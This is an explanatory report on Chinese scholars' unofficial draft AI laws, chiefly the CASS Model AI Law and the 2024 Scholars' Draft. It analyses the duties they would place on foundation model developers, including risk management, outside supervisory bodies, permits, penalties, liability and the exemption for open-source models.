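# Duties of foundation model developers in Chinese scholars' draft AI laws

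## What are these draft laws, and do they have any legal force?

The Model AI Law and the Scholars' Draft are unofficial proposals by legal scholars for a Chinese law on artificial intelligence, and neither has legal force. China still had no national AI statute on 4 November 2026, when the business news outlet Caixin published *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*. The government has not published an official draft either, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Both proposals are nonetheless complete bills, with numbered articles and penalties, and would put extra duties on companies that develop foundation models.

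A company trains a foundation model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, on broad data, and it or others can then adapt the model to many tasks. Neither the 2023 Model AI Law nor the Scholars' Draft defines the term. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which led the English translation of the Model AI Law, took it in its international sense, as a model trained on large amounts of data and usable for many different applications. Zhou's comment appeared in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a set of expert comments from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

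The drafts also distinguish between developers and providers. A developer designs, trains or tests an AI system (the English translation of the Model AI Law uses "researchers and developers"). A provider offers an AI product or service to others. If one company trains a large language model and a second offers families a homework-help chatbot built on it, the first is a developer and the second is a provider. If the first company also runs its own chat app, it is both. The distinction matters because most of the Chinese rules now in force apply to providers, while the two drafts also apply to the company that trained the model.

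### Who wrote them, and when

The Model AI Law comes from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy in Beijing. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's Cyber and Information Law Research Office, led the team and chaired a CASS research project on AI ethics and regulation. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) describes a larger group of drafters for version 2.0, made up of experts from 20 academies and universities, some of them government advisers on AI legislation, plus one company.

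The Scholars' Draft is an unofficial draft, not a government bill. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, wrote it with six co-authors, including Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the English translation as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, and only the words "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars" after the title mark it as unofficial. CSET's introductory note calls it a "preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", which readers could easily mistake for a government bill.

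The versions appeared in this order:

- **August 2023:** Model AI Law 1.0. Concordia AI organised the English version, DigiChina's *Translation* (2023).
- **7 September 2023:** Model AI Law 1.1, an update that the law firm Akin Gump summarised in *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023).
- **16 March 2024:** the Scholars' Draft. This is the date in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals.
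- **16 April 2024:** Model AI Law 2.0.
- **2025:** Model AI Law 3.0, which its authors also released in a multilingual edition, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*.

The two groups are colleagues more than rivals. Yang, Zhang Linghan and Zhou Hui all contributed to the same journal forum, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024), as did a researcher from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The journal's editors wrote in their introduction that most scholars by then favoured speeding up AI legislation, but that its aims, structure and specific rules were still very much in dispute.

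### How a scholars' draft can feed into a law

When the Chinese government announces that it will draft a law, groups of scholars sometimes write full proposals. Graham Webster, who introduced the DigiChina forum, explains that these proposals sometimes go straight into legislative work, but at other times the process falters. When a proposal does go into legislative work, its influence can be seen in the official draft that the National People's Congress, China's legislature, releases for public comment.

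Webster cites the Personal Information Protection Law, China's main data protection statute, as an example of failure. A government office asked a team that included the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua to work on the subject, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The official effort then stalled for years. By the time legislators resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and the surrounding law had changed so much that the old draft was no longer suitable. Little of its content is visible in the statute that took effect in 2021.

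That precedent is a reason for caution about treating the AI drafts as a preview of legislation. The 2005 team was working at the request of a government office. For the Model AI Law, Webster reports only that its drafters meant it as a reference for legislative work and expected to revise it, and he calls its connection to any eventual AI Law uncertain. Version 1.0 is also more than three years old, and AI is changing faster than data protection did, though the CASS team partly addresses this by issuing new versions. Government advisers helped write version 2.0, which is a reason to expect officials to at least read it, but not necessarily to adopt it.

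### Where the official AI law stands

The official effort began in 2023, when the State Council, China's cabinet, said in its yearly legislative plan that it would work towards an Artificial Intelligence Law. Its 2024 plan listed the law again. The legislature's plans for 2025 and 2026 include AI legislation under the heading of AI's "healthy development", but do not name a specific statute.

The 2026 plans of the State Council and the legislature's Standing Committee, both released on 11 May, leave the form of AI legislation open. In its plan, quoted in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), the State Council promises to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee refers to "legislative projects" in this area, asks the relevant bodies to get on with research and drafting, and says it will schedule deliberation depending on circumstances.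 Its plan gives no title or date for these projects, so the result could be one broad law or several narrow ones.

Some well-placed scholars think narrower laws should come first. One is Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Institute of Law at CASS, the academy whose scholars also drafted a complete AI bill. Zhi told Legal Daily that China's path is to regulate field by field and pass a unified law once conditions are ripe. Zhi argued that AI applications differ so much between industries that a comprehensive law could end up as empty principles. Zhi would wait until lawmakers firmly understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the existing rules work in practice. Zhi listed moving the present rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment into higher-ranking law among the tasks for the next three to five years.

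Officials may since have become more eager to legislate, but the evidence is thin. On 31 July 2026 the technology site ITHome reported in the headline *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, would speed up the AI Law. However, the remarks that the article reports from the agency's spokesman, Jiang Yi, concern risk monitoring and emergency response and do not mention a statute.

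The statement of 3 November is firmer. Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the agency's department for innovation and high technology, told a press conference that China would accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin adds that it would speed up laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Phoenix's *中国给AI装上"安全阀"* (2026) reports Wang as saying that companies would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. In return, developers and operators would have to strengthen risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. This requirement is the closest officials have come to what the two scholars' drafts cover, since it names developers. Neither report gives a date for a draft.

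### A third draft, from Zhejiang University

The "Zhejiang University version" of the AI law is also a scholars' proposal with no official standing. Zhejiang University's law school, two of the university's institutes and the Zhejiang Legislation Research Institute published it, according to Caixin's October report *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026). They launched it as "version 1.0" on 24 September 2026. Over nearly half a year and five rounds of revision, the team cut the text from 174 articles to 99 and visited more than 20 companies, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (2026).

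The draft rests on an idea that Sun Xiaoxia, head of the university's Digital Rule of Law Institute, calls the fit between capability, intelligence and task. A June 2026 essay in a Hong Kong journal, *中國人工智能立法* (2026), sets out the same theory: the main danger lies in a mismatch between what a system can do and how well it understands what it is doing, and longer and longer lists of risks miss this. The draft turns the idea into three scales:

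- **Capability** has four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously. It depends on such things as how independently the system works and which tools it may use.
- **Cognitive maturity** also has four levels. It covers accuracy, robustness, the ability to recognise abnormal inputs, and how readily a human can take over.
- **Task impact** has three levels. The draft presumes a high impact where life and health, personal liberty, education, employment, the courts or public safety are at stake.

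A system that can carry out long chains of operations but cannot reliably notice when something is wrong would be a poor fit for a task that affects personal safety. Sun would give it simpler work rather than scrap it.

This draft does not appear to give foundation model developers special duties. Red Star News describes the grading scheme in some detail and mentions no separate class for foundation models. The draft requires an assessment of a particular version in a particular use and setting, and a new assessment whenever the system or the task changes. A newly trained foundation model has no particular use yet, so the heavier duties would probably apply when someone puts it to use. However, the draft also covers research and testing as stages of the life cycle, and its 99 articles could include a clause aimed at model developers. Sun concedes that the team has yet to work out how to test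 cognitive maturity and how large a gap counts as a misfit.

### What binds model companies now

Chinese model companies are regulated even though China has no AI law. Three instruments matter most, and only one of them clearly applies to a developer that offers no service to the public.

The best-known AI rules in force in China are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven government departments issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China. They require providers to use lawful training data and respect intellectual property. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, which is a form of registration rather than a permit. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and they expressly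 exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to that public.

In the homework example, the measures clearly cover the second company, whether or not it realises this. Zhu and Lü (2026), both practising lawyers, write in *企业AI备案了吗？* that businesses now use large models in customer service, marketing and teaching tools, and often underestimate the question of whether they may simply launch them. The measures cover the first company if it runs a public chat app, but not if it trains the model and keeps it in-house.

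The measures also rank low in the legal order because government departments made them, not the legislature. Zeng Lin, a lawyer interviewed in Zhong's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), says that in copyright cases a court can cite the measures when deciding how much care a company owed, but cannot base a finding of infringement directly on them.

The Cybersecurity Law ranks higher, and in 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to it. The article commits the state to support AI research, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it places no specific duty on developers. Zhi calls the new provisions a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI, which may well be true of what regulators can build on them.

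The ethics review measures, which China released in their final trial version in April 2026, differ in that they apply once an organisation creates a model. Tech companies, universities and other organisations that create AI algorithms, models or systems must set up an ethics review committee or outsource the review, according to CSET's note to its translation of the earlier draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The measures therefore cover developers with no public product.

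The earlier draft shows how ethics reviews might work, though the final text may differ. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* reports that approved projects would generally face a follow-up review at least once a year. Riskier work would need a second review by outside experts, then a follow-up every six months. This category includes models able to mobilise public opinion or channel social consciousness, a description that could easily cover a capable general-purpose language model.

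Ordinary data law also applies to upstream work, such as supplying training data. Zhong recounts a September 2025 case in which the Ministry of Public Security found that a company selling training-data services had processed face data without the required privacy assessment, and the local police penalised the company and ordered it to correct the practice. A laboratory that trains a foundation model purely for its own use must therefore satisfy an ethics committee and obey data and copyright law, but the 2023 measures do not require it to submit a filing or a security assessment to the authorities.

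## What would the CASS Model AI Law require of foundation model developers?

Article 43 of version 1.0 would give foundation model developers six duties, whether or not they offer anything to the public. Most are one sentence long. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) prints the Chinese text beneath the English, and the two differ significantly in a few places.

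The definition of a developer is one such place. The English covers people and organisations that conduct AI research and development, while the Chinese covers those that do only that (仅从事). Read literally, the Chinese would exclude any company that trains a model and also runs its own chat app, so Article 43 would miss many of the companies it seems intended to cover. The drafters can hardly have meant this. Their leader, Zhou Hui, describes companies that run foundation model platforms as both developers and providers in *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024), an article on how such companies should govern safety risks. An actual statute would still need to fix the wording.

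### Managing risks, models and data

Article 43 would require foundation model developers to set up a system to prevent, monitor and handle risks to national security, the public interest, the rights of individuals and organisations, and economic order. A company would probably do this by putting someone in charge, listing the main risks, testing for them during training and watching for them after release. Article 38 already requires every AI developer to manage risks from design through to testing, so Article 43 mainly adds the list of harms. It sets no maximum level of risk and does not require a company to stop training when it finds a serious danger.

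The duty to manage models and data is even vaguer. A company might comply by recording where its training data came from, which version of the model is in use and who can copy it. But "data management" could equally refer to privacy, copyright or data quality, and Article 43 does not specify which.

Both duties apply "in accordance with national regulations", so other regulations would have to specify what developers must do. In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, the lawyer Hunter Dorwart pointed out that the draft relies in many places on existing standards and regulations, and Qiheng Chen noted that it leaves room for later rules written specifically for foundation models. That flexibility is useful because the technology changes quickly, but until those rules exist, almost any documented system might satisfy Article 43.

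### Duties towards companies that build on the model

Article 43 of the CASS Model AI Law would require foundation model developers to write open, fair and impartial rules for using their models. The rules would set out the obligations of developers and providers who use the model, which the English translation misrenders as "providers of the foundation model". Much as with an app store's terms, the company that trained the model would set requirements for, say, a homework-help company that uses it. The article does not settle whether a foundation model developer may refuse a customer or favour its own apps.

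The same clause bars developers from abusing a dominant market position but does not define dominance. Article 14 already bars anyone from using an advantage in algorithms, data or platforms for monopolistic conduct, so the clause probably emphasizes an existing rule more than it creates a new one.

Developers must also help other companies meet their obligations. Under other articles, for example, if the homework chatbot also marked exams, a pupil could ask its provider to explain a mark, and the model's developer would have to cooperate. Chen argued that such duties would stop developers from escaping responsibility through contract wording or by citing business secrets. The point about contracts is convincing, but Article 38 requires developers to share their risk records only if trade secrets stay protected, and it does not name anyone to decide whether a claim of secrecy is genuine.

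Article 34, which covers all AI developers, sets more specific rules for emergencies. A provider that discovers a security defect must tell the developer, who must evaluate the defect immediately. If the problem arose during development, the developer must warn the other providers and suspend or withdraw the product until the problem is fixed. Suspending or withdrawing a foundation model over one flaw could disable hundreds of apps. The article makes no exception for minor flaws, so regulators would need to apply it with some restraint.

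Finally, Article 43 would require a developer to take "necessary measures", such as ending service, against companies that severely violate the law. To do this, the developer would have to know a good deal about its customers. Because Article 14 bans content that incites subversion or damages the national image, the developer could end up enforcing political speech rules as well as safety rules. Article 43 leaves unclear whether a regulator must first find a violation, and it gives the customer no right of appeal. A developer could also use this power against a competitor, and the ban on abusing dominance might matter most in such cases.

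### The outside body and the yearly report

Each developer would have to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the development of its foundation model. Article 43 does not specify who chooses or pays the members, what they may see, or whether they can delay a release. A developer might therefore be able to comply by appointing a panel of sympathetic professors that meets twice a year.

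The clause also makes the developer responsible for a yearly social responsibility report, but it is unclear who would write it. Jason Zhou's comment for DigiChina describes it as a report by the independent body, though the text does not state this. The more natural reading of the Chinese is that the company reports on itself, because a semicolon separates the report from the body and the developer is the subject of the whole list. Outsiders might publish criticism that a company would leave out. The article also does not require the report to include test results or incidents, so a company could fill it with good news.

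Much of Article 43 appears to be adapted from Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 58 also calls for an independent body made up mainly of outsiders, fair platform rules, an end to service for serious violators, and regular social responsibility reports. But it concerns the handling of personal data, while Article 43 would have outsiders supervise research and development. Article 58 also applies only to important internet platforms with huge numbers of users and complex businesses. Article 43 has no size threshold, so even a ten-person start-up with a small foundation model would need an independent body.

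### Where safety testing comes in

None of the six duties expressly requires a developer to test its model. That requirement comes from other articles, which apply to different groups:

| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | All AI developers and providers | Test security before putting the AI into use or on the market |
| 39 | All AI developers and providers | Carry out safety/security evaluations under national regulations |
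| 42 | Developers of AI on the negative list | Evaluate safety/security during development, keep technical documentation and run a quality management system |

The difference in timing matters because a model can be dangerous before its release, for example if someone steals it. Under Article 33, a company could finish training an unlisted model before testing it at all. Article 39 might require earlier evaluations, but only if the regulations do.

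The draft law also doesn't make clear what the tests should look for. Article 33 mentions security risks associated with network data, which suggests hacking and data leaks more than risks such as a model helping someone build a weapon. But the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a regulator could read the duty more broadly.

### The negative list and its permits

The negative list is the draft's strictest control. Companies would need a permit to develop or provide any product or service on it, while providers of everything else would only have to file. The national AI regulator would lead the writing of the list and update it periodically. Under Article 23, it would consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm could result if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, stole or illegally used it. These criteria cover sabotage and misuse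 well but do not clearly cover harm caused by a system's own faults.

The permit process has five main steps:

1. **Qualifying.** The applicant must be a legal entity established in mainland China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It also needs suitable experts, funding, safeguards, emergency plans and an ethics review system.
2. **Applying.** The company submits evidence of all this, along with technical records and a security assessment report, before it begins the work.
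3. **Review.** The regulator checks the application within 10 working days. If it is complete, the regulator decides within 45 days of accepting it, with a possible 10-day extension, and must give written reasons for a refusal.
4. **Changes.** Each permit has a set duration and scope. The company must apply again if technical improvements, new uses or new kinds of users change the risks.
5. **Suspension.** The regulator may suspend a permit after a violation involving a major security incident, or after repeated incidents or penalties. It may revoke the permit if the problems continue.

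This process suits a finished model better than an untrained one. A company seeking permission to train a model would have to submit a security assessment before there was anything to test. It might also need a new permit for each major upgrade, and a wait of nearly two months is long when companies release models so often.

Article 43 applies to a foundation model whether or not it is on the list, but the permit and the stricter duties in Article 42 apply only if the regulator lists the model or a product based on it. A developer of an unlisted model would not have to file, because Article 44 puts that duty on providers, who must file within 10 working days of launching a service. Regulators might therefore first learn of an in-house model from its developer's yearly report.

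The law's strictness would depend largely on the length of the list, which could be short or very long. Mingli Shi warned in the DigiChina forum that a broad or vague list could hold back technological progress, and said the draft lacked criteria for it. Article 23 does give some criteria, but they are so general that a regulator could use them to justify almost any list.

Filing may also resemble a permit in practice. *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) reports that regulators already treat filing for generative AI more like licensing, by withholding acceptance until satisfied that a model is safe. The draft would make withholding acceptance harder, because filing would come after launch and Article 45 would require the authorities to accept complete paperwork within 30 working days.

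### Penalties

A developer that breached Article 43 would usually get a chance to put things right before paying a fine. Under Article 61, the regulator would order corrections, issue a warning, confiscate illegal gains and order the company to suspend or end its service. Fines would follow if the company refused to comply, or if the case was serious:

| | Company | Managers and others directly responsible |
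|---|---|---|
| Refusal to make corrections | Up to 1 million yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Serious violation | Up to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue | 100,000 to 1 million yuan |

Article 61 gives two limits on fines, 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue, but does not say which applies. For a company with 100 billion yuan in revenue, the limit could be either 50 million or 4 billion yuan. In serious cases the regulator could also suspend the business or have its licence revoked, though the article does not say what makes a violation serious. Under Article 69, a company can avoid administrative punishment if its compliance programme passes an evaluation.

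As written, Article 61 sets no penalty for breaching the safety testing duty in Article 33, because it covers only Articles 34 to 51. This is probably a numbering mistake. The range includes Article 51, which lists the regulator's own tasks, and moving it back by one gives Articles 33 to 50, which is exactly the chapter on developers' and providers' obligations. Article 63, which penalizes work without a permit, also cites the wrong article.

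Enforcement would also depend on the new regulator, the National AI Office. Shi pointed out that several agencies still share supervision of privacy in China, even though the law gives one of them a coordinating role. The new office would need explicit powers, and Shi thought lawmakers would also have to limit those of existing agencies.

### Why treat a model developer as a platform?

Zhou Hui's 2024 article gives the fullest case for these duties. Zhou argues that a company offering a foundation model to users and other businesses is a platform, and is well placed to find and reduce the model's risks. The company knows how it designed and trained the model, so it can often spot a flaw and respond faster than a regulator. Apps built on the model also inherit its defects, so the developer could help all of them by correcting a bias in the model, whereas the homework company could only patch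 its own chatbot.

This is a good argument for making developers do the safety work, but not for trusting them to judge the results, as Zhou Hui concedes. Companies have strong reasons to deal with illegal content and privacy leaks, which can bring penalties and drive users away. They have much less reason to look for subtle biases that are expensive to fix and that few customers notice.

Zhou Hui sees other weaknesses. Ethics codes include principles such as fairness, but companies disagree about what fairness means in practice. Thorough testing takes a lot of computing power, which smaller companies may not be able to afford. Audits can become a formality if the auditors don't understand how a model works in a particular setting.

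Outside experts and supervisory committees may lack the power and resources to influence a company's decisions, and Article 43 of Version 1.0 requires such a body without giving it either. Zhou Hui's remedies include turning ethical principles into legal duties and technical standards, publishing audit results, and creating supervisory bodies that include consumer representatives. Zhou Hui also proposes tax relief on safety spending for companies that meet national standards and accept inspections. This would help companies pay for testing but is unlikely to make them look for problems they would rather not find.

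### Open-source models and the later versions

Chen's main objection to version 1.0 was that it did not treat open-source models separately. Researchers may release a model without the money for years of compliance work, and open models help spread knowledge and put competitive pressure on dominant companies. The objection is strong because the definition of a developer includes individuals. One person who published a small foundation model would have to set up an outside body and issue a report every year. Ending service to violators would also be difficult, since people who have downloaded a model can run it without its developer.

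Open source is more prominent in the later versions. The summary of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) lists it among the subjects covered. The summary of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* mentions open-source incentives, along with tax incentives and third-party evaluation systems, as support for small and medium-sized companies. These additions don't necessarily answer Chen, because a developer could receive an incentive to publish a model and still have to meet the duties that come with it.

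Version 3.0 also introduces a "safe harbour" that would limit liability for generative AI. This version may be the updated proposal described in MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules*. That proposal recommends stronger protection for service providers accused of infringement and would clarify when developers can rely on fair use, an exception to copyright, to train open-source foundation models. This could protect a small developer from a lawsuit, but it would not remove the requirement for an outside body.

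Version 2.0 kept the special duties for foundation model developers in some form. According to Zhou Hui, it requires systems for managing risks, models and data, and effective action against violations by those using the platform. Zhou Hui also says these rules would ensure that developers put the necessary resources into safety. Article 43 of version 1.0 doesn't require this, so it may be a new duty or only Zhou Hui's view of what the other duties would achieve. The summary of version 3.0 mentions developers' obligations only in general terms, so it is unclear whether they still include the outside body and the yearly report.

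## What would the 2024 Scholars' Draft require of them?

The Scholars' Draft would put its heaviest duties on developers and providers of "critical AI", which includes large foundation models. Most of these duties would not apply to smaller foundation models, whereas Article 43 of the CASS draft applies to foundation models of any size. The Scholars' Draft also excludes free and open-source AI from the whole law, which could now exempt several of China's leading models.

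### How a model becomes critical AI

Article 50 lists four kinds of critical AI:

- AI in critical information infrastructure, such as power and telecoms networks
- AI that significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models that have reached "a certain level" of compute, parameters and scale of use
- anything else that laws or administrative regulations add

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into a model, and parameters are the numbers it learns in training. Article 50 gives no figure for compute, parameters or scale of use. It is also unclear whether a model must pass all three tests, because CSET's translation joins them with "and" while Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China uses "or". Under the "and" reading, a huge model that has just been trained would not count as critical AI until some time after its release, because it has no users yet.

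In the 2024 Beihang University journal symposium by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, Zhang Linghan instead describes the class as foundation models that reach a certain level of capability. Capability is probably a better guide to danger than size, because developers keep building more capable models with the same computing power. But Article 50 contains no capability test.

Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a co-author of the draft, hints in the symposium at where the threshold might fall. Cheng cites the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, and describes it as requiring disclosure only for models more capable than GPT-4. A threshold at that level would have covered few Chinese models in early 2024 but would cover a great many now. This change is a fair reason to keep figures out of the statute, and Article 61 would let the authorities adjust their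 standards as the technology changes.

The gaps in the procedure are harder to defend. Article 62 has the state identify critical AI and announce the results, and Article 53 requires a provider to register once it receives notice. No article requires a developer to report that its model has grown large enough to qualify as critical AI. The draft also sets no deadline for the decision and no special procedure for contesting it.

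It is also unclear who would decide which AI is critical. The draft creates no new AI regulator, and Article 59 divides supervision among existing government departments. That works reasonably well for medical AI, but a general-purpose language model belongs to no single industry. Cheng cites a British government white paper that raises this problem and recommends stronger central coordination. Article 58 would set up a coordination mechanism but would not make it responsible for identifying critical AI.

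### What one developer would have to do

If the model company in the homework example sells access to its language model and also runs its own chat app, it is a provider as well as a developer.

Before release, a foundation model developer would have to carry out the same assessment as other developers and providers. Article 42 requires them to check for bias, effects on the public interest and individual rights, and security risks. They must also check that any required ethics review has taken place and that their safeguards are lawful, effective and proportionate to the risk. The company may do this itself or hire an outside firm. It must repeat the assessment after significant changes and keep the report for at least three years, but it does not have to send the report to anyone.

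Under this duty, even a small company with a simple chatbot would have to do an assessment, so Cheng goes too far in telling Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that the draft "only focuses on regulating key AI." In the symposium, Cheng also reports that companies already struggle to tell model evaluation from ethics review, and asks for a single system. Article 42 would leave the two reviews separate and make one a checklist item in the other.

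Once the authorities identify the model as critical AI, the company's duties would grow considerably:

1. **Security measures (Article 51).** The company must plan, build and put into use its safeguards at the same time as the AI itself. It must give priority to "secure and trustworthy" equipment and services. As a developer, it must also write rules for data labelling and audit the results.
2. **A security unit and a named person (Article 52).** The company sets up a specialised unit and appoints someone to supervise development and safeguards. It publishes that person's contact details and gives the authorities the name.
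3. **Registration (Article 53).** As a provider, the company registers on a national platform within 7 working days of receiving notice. The authorities then have 30 working days to complete the filing or ask for more material.
4. **A risk assessment at least once a year (Article 54).** The company fixes any problems promptly and reports to the authorities. Again it may assess itself.
5. **Risk disclosure (Article 55).** The company monitors for security risks and tells users about those it finds. It must also give users a practical way to supervise the system.
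6. **An emergency plan (Article 56).** After an incident the company activates the plan, takes remedial measures and reports to the authorities. It may interrupt the service when necessary.
7. **Notice of corporate changes (Article 57).** The company reports a merger, division or dissolution, and handles the AI as the authorities require.

Article 51 fits badly with the rest of the scheme because a company can hardly plan safeguards for critical AI from the start if it only learns that its model is critical after people have begun using it. A cautious company would probably prepare for any large model as if it were sure to receive the notice, but others could wait until it came.

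Article 57 could be more powerful than it looks, because it would apparently let the authorities decide what happens to a model if the company behind it fails, including who can take it over. This would be useful if the model were dangerous, but the article sets no limits on what the authorities may demand.

The draft omits two of the more distinctive duties in the CASS draft, a yearly social responsibility report and a supervisory body of outsiders. The security unit is part of the company, and the yearly assessment goes to officials, not the public, so outside scrutiny would come mainly from the state. Article 62 requires the authorities to assess critical AI regularly or commission certification, carry out random inspections and tests, and order audits where necessary. This could be much tougher than oversight by a supervisory body if the authorities have staff who can test a large model.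 But the public would learn little, because Article 62 does not require the authorities to publish their findings.

### "General AI" and the duty of value alignment

Article 77 would require developers of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) to make their systems safe and trustworthy through "value alignment and other technical means". Value alignment means shaping a system to behave in line with human values and intentions, though the draft does not define it or specify whose values count. Developers would also have to regularly assess safety based on risks and the system's capabilities, report the results to the authorities, and make the system more transparent and explainable.

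The Chinese term can mean either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which many English speakers take to mean AI that matches human intelligence, or general-purpose AI. CSET's translator explains in a footnote that the translation uses "general AI" because Article 94 defines the term as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that can be applied in multiple fields, without mentioning human intelligence. But the English text of Article 77 still uses "AGI" in its heading and body, so someone who reads only that article could easily misunderstand whom it covers.

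The draft defines the term in Article 94, so reading Article 77 by that definition is much stronger than taking the term to mean human-level AI. Under the Article 94 definition, Article 77 covers any language model that can tutor a child, write code and draft a contract. If the term meant human-level AI, Article 77 would have covered nobody in 2024, and companies could now dispute whether they had reached that level.

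Under the broad reading, however, a start-up with a modest language model could escape the critical AI duties and still have to align its model and report its safety assessments, because Article 77 has no size threshold and does not depend on a notice from the authorities. This would undo much of the relief that the drafters say they want for ordinary developers.

Still, of the draft's duties, Article 77 comes closest to current worries about advanced AI. It ties assessments to what a system can do and applies to developers even before they launch a product. It would be more useful if it specified which capabilities to test for and what a developer must do after a bad result.

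### Who pays for harm

Article 85 would make it easier to win damages from a provider of critical AI. The provider would be liable unless it could prove that it was not at fault, whereas a provider of ordinary AI would be liable if it failed to meet its obligations under the law. This would help injured people because they have little chance of finding out how a company tested its model, while the company has the records.

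Article 85 presumes fault only in providers, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that it holds developers responsible unless they can prove otherwise. A company that trained a model and left others to offer it would not face the presumption. The draft also leaves open whether an app becomes critical AI merely because it runs on a critical foundation model. If it does, the small homework company would have to prove that it was not at fault for a model it did not train and cannot inspect.

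Under Article 90, if someone builds a fraud chatbot on a foundation model, the people who develop, provide or use the chatbot are liable. The foundation model's provider shares that liability if it knew or should have known about the illegal activity, failed to take the necessary measures and so caused damage. Liability is then joint and several, so a victim could claim the whole loss from the foundation model's provider, which is often the only party with enough money to pay.

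Much will depend on how "should know" is interpreted. A company that runs the model on its own servers can look for signs of abuse and close an account. But the article does not specify how closely the company must watch its customers, and a strict reading would push companies to monitor a great deal of private use.

The foundation model developer must also sign a contract with each downstream developer, provider or user. The contract must cover the scope of authorisation, limits on use, legal liability and the handling of risks. The homework company can then rely on this contract, but it will probably have to accept the model company's standard terms.

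Cheng argues in the symposium for dividing liability, because current law puts too much of it on service providers, who have little control over the technology. Article 90 nonetheless makes the downstream companies liable first and the model company liable only in cases of known or obvious abuse. This works for deliberate fraud, where the fraudster is plainly to blame, but less well when the homework chatbot gives harmful answers because of a flaw in the underlying model that only the model company could have fixed.

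### Fines and leniency

Article 82 sets the same fines as the CASS draft, except that the percentage cap for a serious violation is 5% of the previous year's turnover instead of 4%. Managers and others directly responsible could also be temporarily barred from senior posts, including those in charge of AI security. That would give the person named under Article 52 a strong reason to speak up inside the company.

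Unlike the penalty rules in the CASS draft, Article 82 of the Scholars' Draft covers violations of any provision of the law, so a numbering mistake could not leave the testing duty without a penalty.

Article 93 would let the authorities reduce or waive administrative penalties for a company that has put a risk compliance system into practice, cooperates with investigators, corrects the problem and accepts its punishment. Criminal penalties could also be reduced or waived for developers and providers that have such a system and admit guilt. This rewards companies for preparing before anything goes wrong. But the draft has no test of whether a compliance system works, and a system that failed to prevent a crime is not obviously effective. Without such a test, large companies with good lawyers would benefit most.

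### The open-source exclusion

Article 95 would exempt free and open-source AI from the entire law. The developer of a qualifying model, however large, would not have to carry out pre-release assessment, registration or value alignment.

Article 90 separately exempts open-source foundation models from shared liability for downstream abuse, which is puzzling because they would not need this exemption if the law did not apply to them at all. The two exemptions are consistent if Article 90 is meant for open-source models that are not free. Alternatively, the drafters may have added the exemptions at different times and never compared them.

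The exclusion matters far more now than it did in March 2024. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 all have downloadable weights. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes widespread global adoption of Chinese open-weight models, with substantial support from the Chinese government.

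It is unclear whether these models qualify, because the draft does not define "free" or "open-source". "Open-source" might require a developer to publish its code and training data as well as the weights, which many companies do not do. For "free", the drafters use *mianfei* (免费) in the symposium, which means free of charge. But Webster reports that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Alibaba now seek a share of revenue from outside companies that run their models for customers, so a model could be free for a student to download but not for a cloud company to host.

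A company could easily move in and out of the law's coverage, as Alibaba's releases show. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own paid interface, which the law would cover, then returned to publishing weights for its top models with Qwen 3.8. Other companies may stop publishing the weights of their newest models, which would bring those models under the law. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites an April report by the media outlet ChinaTalk that some Chinese labs had started withholding their latest weights.

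Han Xuzhi, another of the drafters, defends the exclusion in the symposium. Han argues that people who publish an open model can hardly control what others do with it, and that extra duties would damage an open-source community that the AI industry depends on. Han would exclude the act of providing AI free and open-source, so a company that charges for a service built on an open model would still fall under the law. Zhang likewise writes that whoever builds on an open-source foundation model should bear the legal liability.

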